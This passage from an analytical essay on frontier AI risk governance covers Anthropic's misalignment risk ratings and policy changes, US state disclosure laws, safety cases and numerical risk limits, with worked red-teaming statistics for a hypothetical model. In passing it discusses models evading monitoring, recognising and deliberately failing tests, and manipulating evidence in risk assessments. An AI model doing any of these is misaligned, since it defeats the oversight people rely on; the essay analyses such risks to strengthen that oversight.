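| Unknown, severe, appears across most situations | Very low (claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, appears only in certain situations | Low, taken together with harm (claim 4) | Low, taken together with chance (claim 4) | Low (claim 5) |

Each claim has supporting claims. For claim 3, Anthropic argues that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe misalignment across the board, and that models it deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to catch. It also argues that misaligned behaviour is unlikely to appear in use without first appearing in training, and that its tests remain reliable even if a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic became less confident in the second of these arguments after the Hugging Face break-in.

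Most of the ratings depend on Claim 1, which is not in the table. The claim is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If that is right, the lack of evidence of severe misalignment is reassuring, but if it is wrong, several ratings are too low at once, and multiplying them makes the overall risk look much lower than it is.

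Words like "low" are also imprecise. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 100, multiplying two low chances gives the first reader 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 10,000, although both have followed the argument correctly. Breaking the argument into separate claims is still much better than giving only a verdict, because a critic can identify the claim that fails. For example, the LessWrong post finds the support for claims 7 and 8 unsatisfying because Anthropic's case against unlisted routes is essentially that it tried hard to think of some.

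Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, had rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models.

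After the risk rating, Anthropic must weigh the risks against the benefits and explain the result. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) has a section for each step. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide. Axios reported that in August Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 and was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic's policy does not specify a rating that would have required it to act differently. Readers can therefore judge whether Anthropic's reasons are good, but they can't check its decision against a set limit on risk.

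### Disclosure as a legal duty

Some American states now require other companies to publish something, though not in this much detail. In 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed that September, puts this approach into law. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but they must disclose them truthfully.

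The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year
- publish any significant change within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in it
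- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires serious incidents to be reported, and protects employees who report dangers. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe the kind of material they removed and why.

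New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Legislators had originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version instead relies on published frameworks and reports, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has since followed with a broadly similar law.

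In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund find that the contents of Anthropic's risk reports are broadly consistent with what California expects in quarterly summaries. The main difference for outsiders is that Anthropic publishes its reports, while the summaries go to a state office.

These laws let the state check developers, but only against what the developers themselves wrote. California lets a company loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

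### The lost pause, self-grading and rare outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of this commitment, because they think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny, and perhaps a response from regulators. A pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, which a report admitting high risk but defending deployment would not.

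Williams and Freund became more favourable to dropping Anthropic's commitment as they studied it more closely, partly because it had always been weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. From 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say a company in that position could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer dropping the promise because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

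Some people had taken the promise literally. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He points out that METR's original proposal allowed exceptions, and says he never expected such policies to produce a substantial voluntary pause.

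Anthropic has kept a narrower commitment to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists. Since April, Anthropic (2026) has stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this doesn't give anyone else the right to demand a pause.

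The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Karnofsky replies that the company cannot revise its policy casually, since he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to achieve it. That difficulty does slow changes, but the pause commitment lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic removed it before it had ever required a pause.

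The second large complaint, from Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest easy commitments that would have helped, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. METR, an outside reviewer, has already found a serious weakness in the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

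Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text requires a report to be good. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports, and companies with weaker reports to feel pressure to improve. Williams and Freund hope for this too, but they fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports.

Anthropic's reports contain things that a company might prefer to hide. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August, an eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' traffic. Mowshowitz had doubted that risk reports would be worth much, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he writes, "It turns out I was wrong." His condition is that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst of it. Disclosing the gap is good evidence of candour, but the gap also shows why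 his condition matters. Anthropic first used those filters in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap disclosed in August must have been open when it published its February report, and a reader of that report could not have checked whether the filters were running.

Outside review could partly close this gap, but version 3.4 requires it only in rare cases. Either the Trust must ask for a review, or a model must have crossed the automated research threshold and the report must have significant redactions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold effective increase in scale would have to bring an 81-fold increase. Version 3.4 also clarifies that steady or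 slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

In defence, Karnofsky argues that a reviewer sees highly sensitive information and can damage the company unfairly, and that few candidates have both the expertise and the independence. He hopes a distant deadline will push Anthropic to practise early, and the company has begun pilot reviews. He admits that the threshold should ideally be lower. Williams and Freund reply that if suitable reviewers are scarce, Anthropic could do more to help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

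The timing of the review is the hardest part to defend. Anthropic warns in its own recommendations that, once models reach the automated research threshold, they might be doing much of the work behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A reviewer who starts only then would have to judge material that the models under review may have helped produce, without having checked earlier reports when the evidence was easier to trust.

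## The case for requiring a structured safety argument

An outside reader who found a flaw in Anthropic's August report could not have delayed a release. Supporters of safety cases would instead require a developer to argue that a particular deployment is safe enough, and to deploy only if someone with the power to refuse accepts the argument.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes safety cases as starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Under a capability threshold, by contrast, a developer can release a model that falls below the threshold without anyone explaining why that level of capability is tolerable. A safety case can cite the developer's framework but must also justify it. If M's developer had promised extra safeguards at a gain of 25 percentage points, its safety case would have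 to explain why a gain of 24 points is acceptable without them.

Safety cases also partly answer Anthropic's complaint that nobody can write good requirements several model generations ahead. A regulator doesn't have to guess in advance which tests and safeguards a model will need, because the developer chooses them to suit the model it has built and then has to show that they are enough.

### Origins in other dangerous industries

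Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed they were safe by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt this approach, because a company could follow all the rules without working out how its own plant might fail.

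The best-known of these accidents is the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and British regulations followed in 1992. The regulator must accept an operator's case before the installation may run, so it both reviews the argument and decides. In other industries, the developer writes the case, a separate reviewer checks it, and a board or an authority decides.

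A safety case has to argue about outcomes. Claims about the process, such as "we used the best available tests", or about the product, such as "the design meets the standard", are not enough, because both could be true of a system that goes on to kill people.

### How a case fits together

Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. In their sketch of a case for a frontier model, the scope allows for a year of improvements in the prompts and tools that people use with the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Once changes exceed that scope, the case no longer applies and the developer has to write a new one.

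Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The usual method, Goal Structuring Notation, came out of the University of York in the 1990s and has a shape for each part:

- A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim that the developer wants the reader to believe.
- A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the smaller claims below it add up to the larger one above.
- A circle holds a solution, meaning a piece of evidence such as a test report.
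- A rounded box gives context, such as the version of the model or the meaning of "unacceptable". Ovals hold assumptions and justifications.

The reader starts with the main claim at the top and follows the arrows down to the evidence, asking at each step why anyone should believe the claim.

Strategies are the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found an example in a published template that uses a related notation. The template links the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly to evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is sufficient. A reader could therefore accept every test result and still have no reason to accept the claim.

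A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It can concern a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. With M, someone could object that a jailbreak already exists, that the red team logged its attempts carelessly, or that 3,000 failures by paid testers are weak evidence of what determined criminals could do. The developer has to refute each defeater, change the model or the case to address it, or state it openly as a remaining doubt.

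Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend bringing in outsiders specifically to find defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case), since a developer has blind spots about its own system. They propose ranking defeaters by how much each could reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve.

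### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Most safety cases for AI rely on some mix of three arguments.

An inability argument is a claim that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it. It is the simplest of the three because it needs no claims about safeguards or the model's motives. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues treated making good inability cases as an urgent near-term problem. Since Claude Opus 4 and Astra, frontier developers have no longer been able to count on this argument for the risks that people worry about most.

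A control argument is that the model has the ability to cause the harm but safeguards will prevent it. These safeguards may be aimed at users, as M's filters are, or at the model itself. In the second case the argument usually includes an inability claim too, because monitoring is only useful if the model can't evade it. Claim 1 in Anthropic's August report, that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, is an example. Control arguments that depend on reading a model's written reasoning may be getting weaker. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor and that nobody yet knows how to deploy unmonitorable ones safely.

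In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could do harm and could get past its safeguards, but won't. This is the hardest argument to support, since good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. It also doesn't cover the risk that someone steals a copy of the model and retrains it.

A developer may need different arguments for different dangers from the same model. If M is too weak at programming to threaten a power grid, its developer could make an inability argument for that danger and rely on a control argument for biological risks.

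### A small case for M

M's developer wants to show that offering M to the public through its own servers for the next six months does not pose an unacceptable risk of a biological attack. Because M tripled the novices' pass rate, the developer can't plausibly argue inability, so it makes a control argument. It aims to cover each route by which M could contribute to an attack, and the argument works only if all five of these claims are true.

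| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. M adds to the danger mainly by helping novices | Interviews with biologists | The trial included no trained biologists |
| 2. Attackers almost never get dangerous help from the hosted model | 3,000 failed red-team attempts | Real attackers may be more skilled or more patient |
| 3. Nobody steals the weights | An outside test of security | An insider could copy them |
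| 4. The developer catches anyone who does get help before they can use it | Practice drills | In the logs, a careful attacker may look like a student |
| 5. The safeguards in use are the ones the red team tested | Automatic daily checks | Some traffic may bypass the filters |

The defeater for claim 5 is realistic, given that Anthropic's filters missed contractors' traffic for eleven months. But claim 2 is the weakest. Its evidence is consistent with about 10 successful attacks in the six months the case covers, even if real attackers are no better than the red team. The phrase "almost never" obscures this. The case would then depend mostly on claim 4, and drills can't measure how well the developer would catch someone trying hard to look harmless.

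More red-teaming would help, but the developer could also narrow the scope of the release. If it offered M only to fifty vetted laboratories and expected 200 malicious attempts a year from them, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one success every five years. The same 3,000 red-team attempts would support this smaller release much better. But the laboratories employ trained biologists, and the trial tested only novices, so the change would strengthen claim 2 but weaken claim 1. Writing out the case lets the developer see this tradeoff before it signs a contract with any laboratory.

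### From confidence in the parts to confidence in the whole

A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the five claims may feel about 95% sure of the case. That is too high. If the claims are independent, so that learning that one is false would not change the reviewer's view of the others, the chance that all five are true is

*0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77*

Doubts about M are probably not independent. An attacker skilled enough to beat the filters is likely to be good at hiding from the monitors too, so claims 2 and 4 tend to fail together. This overlap raises confidence that all five claims are true, because it leaves fewer cases in which any of them is false. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false and all five can only fail together, confidence that all are true is 95%. In the worst case, they never fail together, so the chances of failure add up to 25%. A developer that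 doesn't know how its claims depend on one another can therefore justify only 75% confidence.

The 77% measures how well the argument supports its conclusion. It does not mean that M has a 23% chance of causing a disaster, since a claim can be false without causing harm, for example if a thief copies the weights but never uses them.

Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations, which they call the "product" and "sum of doubts" methods, on a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. Under either method, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% confidence overall. They expect developers to find this very hard, especially where a component is a forecast. A complete case would be harder still because it would have more components. With 50, for example, each would need about 99.9%.

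No current test can support a figure like 99.9% for a claim about what strangers will do with a frontier model. The arithmetic can still show a developer where to put its effort. If the five claims are independent, and the reviewer is only 60% sure of claim 2 and 95% sure of each of the other four, confidence in M's case falls to about 49%. Making the other four certain would raise it only to 60%, while bringing claim 2 up to 95% would raise it to 77%.

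Confidence in a safety case also depends on how its arguments are combined. M's case needs every claim to be true, but a developer can also give two separate arguments for the same claim, so that only one has to hold. If the two arguments are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that both fail is 1%. With this structure, shared weaknesses do reduce confidence. If both arguments rely on tests that M could have recognised and deliberately failed, discovering that it did so may undermine both, and the second argument adds little to the 90% confidence that the first provides.

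A developer can also make a more modest claim with more confidence. M's red-team results are weak evidence that no attacker will succeed, but they support the claim that no more than about 20 a year will, as long as real attackers resemble the red team. Someone then has to decide whether 20 successful attackers a year is tolerable, which is a question about numerical limits on risk.

The remaining question is where the 95% came from. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance each level of danger requires. Frontier developers have no equivalent, and they have no record of how often such claims turned out to be true for earlier models. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Their experts are all language models, so an outsider can rerun the exercise and read how the panel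 reached each figure. That is an advantage over a number from an unnamed employee, but similar models may share the same mistakes, and rerunning the panel would reproduce them. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to produce credibly but thought the attempt improved the safety case anyway. It seems right to use the numbers for that purpose, so a figure of 77% should prompt debate about claim 2 rather than be treated as a measurement of M.

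### Keeping a case current

M's safety case describes the model and its users on the day of signing. Within months, customers will have connected M to new tools, and attackers will have traded jailbreaks. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, proposes a partly automated way to keep the case current, borrowed from the self-driving car industry. The developer attaches safety performance indicators, which are measurements with preset limits, to individual claims. When an indicator passes its limit, the system marks the claim and every higher-level claim that depends on it as doubtful, and alerts the people responsible for the deployment.

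For M, the developer could attach three:

- For claim 2, the number of jailbreaks that a standing red team finds each month, with a limit of zero.
- Also for claim 2, the number of malicious attempts, with a limit of 20,000 a year, since the case assumed no more than that.
- For claim 5, the share of traffic that passes through the filters, with a limit of 100%.

The last of these might have caught Anthropic's gap in days. But an indicator can only track what the developer knows how to measure. The developer couldn't learn from M's logs that trained biologists were the real danger, so the indicator for claim 1 would stay green until a person questioned the claim. Claim 4 has a similar problem, because the attackers who matter are the ones the developer didn't notice. Indicators are therefore best at catching drift in a case that was sound to begin with.

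### Who can refuse at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before the external launch of any model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. In September 2025 it extended this review to large internal deployments of models that reach its levels for machine learning research. Models deployed internally could do damage before any customer had access to them. The company writes, reviews and accepts these cases itself.

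In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI calls for safety arguments at an even earlier stage. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

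The governance steps are more specific than that phrase suggests. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, describes them roughly as follows:

1. The team in charge of a training run writes the safety case.
2. Someone from a different team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
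3. Senior leaders review the case. They include research heads or vice-presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. The leader responsible for the run answers for the case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.
5. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
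6. If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The vetoes let a single reviewer stop a run, which is a considerable change from the purely advisory role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But most of the people with a veto also want the run to succeed, and the head of research is unlikely to cancel the company's next model. The head of safety's veto probably matters most, and its value depends on whether they can use it more than once without losing their job.

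In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach beyond training by adding a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. As at Google DeepMind, nobody outside the company can refuse approval. OpenAI has so far adopted the structured argument and an internal power to refuse approval, without the independent regulator that offshore operators face.

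### Paper safety

An expensive, seemingly thorough safety case can still be wrong. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished not long before the crash, was riddled with errors. The people who worked on it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the accident.

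Someone writing a safety case for an AI model could easily make the same assumption. Anthropic's August report relies partly on the good record of earlier models. That record is legitimate evidence, and Anthropic offers other evidence too, but a long record without a disaster also reassured the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that the format encourages such mistakes. In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation, she warned that confirmation bias will lead people who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and explain away signs that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe instead.

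Defeaters and dissent reports are attempts to build her advice into the process. In an influential 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues go further and suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is too dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. But by their own account, those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is a poor reason for a reviewer of M not to read both.

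The value of a dissent report also depends on how freely its author can write. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, had co-led its safety cases programme. She and her co-authors deny any wrongdoing, and Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. That is one side of a dispute, but if staff believe that account, they will write milder dissent reports, and readers of the finished safety case could not tell.

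Feakins and colleagues report a different objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people think less clearly, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case, done properly, is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout a system's development. This is a good answer if the developer starts the case early, but a weaker one if a team writes it in the two weeks before launch, when everyone already knows what it has to conclude.

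Their main criticism of the AI literature is that it describes too many cases of this late kind. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are one part of the argument. Much of the work on frontier AI instead argues that a finished model is safe because the developer looked for problems and didn't find any. If AI developers use the name without the methods, Feakins and colleagues argue, they can't cite the record of other industries as a reason to trust the result. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence from those industries that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Such evidence is hard to collect when accidents are rare.

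AI developers can reasonably reply that their position differs from that of engine makers. Nobody specifies a model's abilities part by part, and a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it, so more of the safety argument has to come late. Feakins and colleagues point to choices that developers control, including changes to training that limit what a model learns about weapons. OpenAI's guidelines call for the argument earlier, at reinforcement learning, but by that stage the model has already been trained on most of its data. If M's developer wanted to leave papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, it would have had to decide that months before the guidelines called for a safety case.

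## The case for numerical limits on risk

M's safety case left open whether 20 successful attackers a year would be tolerable. Supporters of numerical limits want society to settle such questions before any developer writes a safety case. Society would set the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm over a given period, and developers would have to show that their risk is below it. A limit for M might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands.

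*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several reasons to set numerical limits on risk. These limits apply to the probability of harm, which is what the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. They also measure different dangers in the same unit. A company that sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology may be accepting far more risk in one area without noticing, and a common limit would reveal that. Like capability thresholds, risk limits are also harder to adjust to suit the results if they are chosen in advance.

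A limit on risk also remains useful for longer than a list of safeguards, because it can stay at 1 in 10,000 a year while developers change how they meet it.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other industries have set numbers like these for decades. Koessler and colleagues collect several.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
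| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| British transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion a year, acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

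The aviation figure amounts to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The British rules use two numbers, and when a risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This principle is known as "as low as reasonably practicable".

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones, so regulators have not found a correct level of risk. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators did try one, using company revenue to measure benefit. They calculated aviation's benefit for each death it risks and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since much of the value of a scientific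 discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

### Limits proposed for AI

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start the risk management process with a numerical limit. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They call the limit a risk tolerance, meaning the total risk from AI systems that society is willing to accept, and want regulators to set it through a democratic process. Until then, they think developers should publish their own tolerances and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

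A tolerance should ideally give a number for both probability and severity. Where severity is hard to measure, Campos and colleagues accept a probability attached to a described event, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is far looser than those in the table above, but it is an example of the format, not a proposed level.

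Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested far stricter numbers. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, it should accept a chance of human extinction no higher than 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. He concludes that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

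Both ends of that range imply a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The same interview quotes technology executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, including 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, but gives no period for them. A limit is meaningless unless it specifies the period, because a 10% chance spread evenly over a century is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, while the same chance over a decade is roughly 1 in 100 a year.

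Russell also told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. In a statement to the US Senate, he said developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. He doesn't think they can do this yet, arguing in comments published by ControlAI, a campaign group, that developers cannot comply with any effective regulation because they don't understand what they are building. His proposal would therefore keep the most dangerous systems off the market until someone develops better methods, and he would regard that as the intended effect of the limit.

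### From a tolerance to working limits

An engineer can't measure "1 in 10,000 a year" on a model, so the developer has to translate it into things that staff can measure. Campos and colleagues adapt a method from nuclear power and aviation called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers there draw event trees, which start from something going wrong and follow its possible consequences, and fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to its possible causes. They then estimate a probability for each branch. For AI, the translation goes roughly as follows:

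1. The developer treats the tolerance as a budget and divides it among dangers. If it wants to build a strong programming model, it might spend more of the budget on cyberattacks and less on everything else.
2. It builds a risk model, which is a threat model with an estimate for each step.
3. It chooses key risk indicators, which are measurements that stand in for the danger. The main one is usually the model's score on some test of capability, but the developer can also track outside signs, such as how often criminals use language models.
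4. It chooses key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. One might be the number of jailbroken conversations per month.
5. It pairs them. For each level of the risk indicator, the risk model gives the level that the control indicator must reach to keep the risk within the tolerance.
6. It measures both during training and after release. If the model reaches a risk level and the safeguards fall short of the paired control level, development stops until they improve.

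Campos and colleagues give an invented example of a capability threshold paired with a safeguard. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the developer must protect its weights to level 3 of a published security scale, so that the chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. Choosing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability and the safeguards determines the third. Since developers have few safeguards against the worst dangers, Campos and colleagues expect that developers will often have to adjust capability.

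OpenAI's thresholds also pair capabilities with safeguards, but in step 5 Campos and colleagues want the pairing to follow from a calculation that others can check. They concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps the risk below the tolerance.

### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt so far also comes from SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each has the same basic form:

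*annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

They broke an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and estimated the chance of completing each step if the previous one worked. They multiplied these chances because an attacker has to complete every step. They first estimated every factor without AI, using records of past attacks. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task in Cybench or in BountyBench, a test built from real software flaws.

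Nobody has data on that, so Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and estimated again. The experts covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which required up to 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible totals for each scenario.

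Experts' estimates varied widely. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. In the ransomware scenario, a few very high estimates of total risk pulled the average of the human estimates above at least three quarters of them. The average could therefore exceed a risk limit while the median stayed below it.

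The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. In two scenarios, the models produced lower risk estimates with the AI of 2025 than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than the original data justified.

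Murray and colleagues also assume in their models that attackers can use the AI without restriction, because determined attackers could usually get past safeguards at the time. The results are therefore closer to inherent risk than to residual risk. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A developer would need that factor before it could use such a model to set control indicators. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but they argue for publishing them because experts who disagree can find the factor they disagree about, which they can't do with a rating of "low".

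### M against a limit of 1 in 10,000

Suppose that a regulator sets M's limit at a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe per year. The simplest risk model has three factors:

*annual risk = malicious attempts per year × chance that an attempt gets help × chance that help leads to catastrophe*

The developer expects 20,000 attempts. Suppose experts settle on 1 in 10,000 for the last factor, because most people who obtain a plan never act on it, and most who act fail.

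The red team's results bear on the middle factor. The earlier bound of about 1 in 1,000 comes from (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, the chance that 3,000 attempts all fail if each has a chance *p* of success, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The bound on the annual risk is therefore

*20,000 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.002 a year*

The bound is twenty times the limit. M may be much safer than this, but its developer has not shown that. To meet the limit, the developer would have to show that *p* is no more than 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 attempts with none succeeding. If one succeeded, the developer would need about 95,000 attempts in total.

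The required number of attempts depends heavily on the last factor, which no red team can measure. In the table below, the first two columns serve as a risk indicator, the third is the paired control indicator, and the fourth shows the effort needed to prove that the control indicator is met.

| What M can do | Chance that help leads to catastrophe | Highest tolerable chance that an attempt gets help | Attempts needed, with no failures |
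|---|---|---|---|
| Gives novices little more than a textbook | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Gives novices a workable plan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Guides novices through the laboratory work | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

One of the calculation's two assumptions about the tests is that the attempts are independent. If the red team had only 30 basic ideas and tried 100 variations of each, and variations of an idea tend to fail together, the 3,000 attempts may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The bound on *p* would then be nearly 10%. Real-world successes are not independent either, because an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can share it, so M might go years without a success and then have thousands in a week.

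The other assumption is that the tests resemble real attacks. If they don't, even 60,000 failed attempts would be weak evidence. Running more of the same tests tightens the bound but doesn't make either assumption more likely to be true.

### What testing can show about very rare failures

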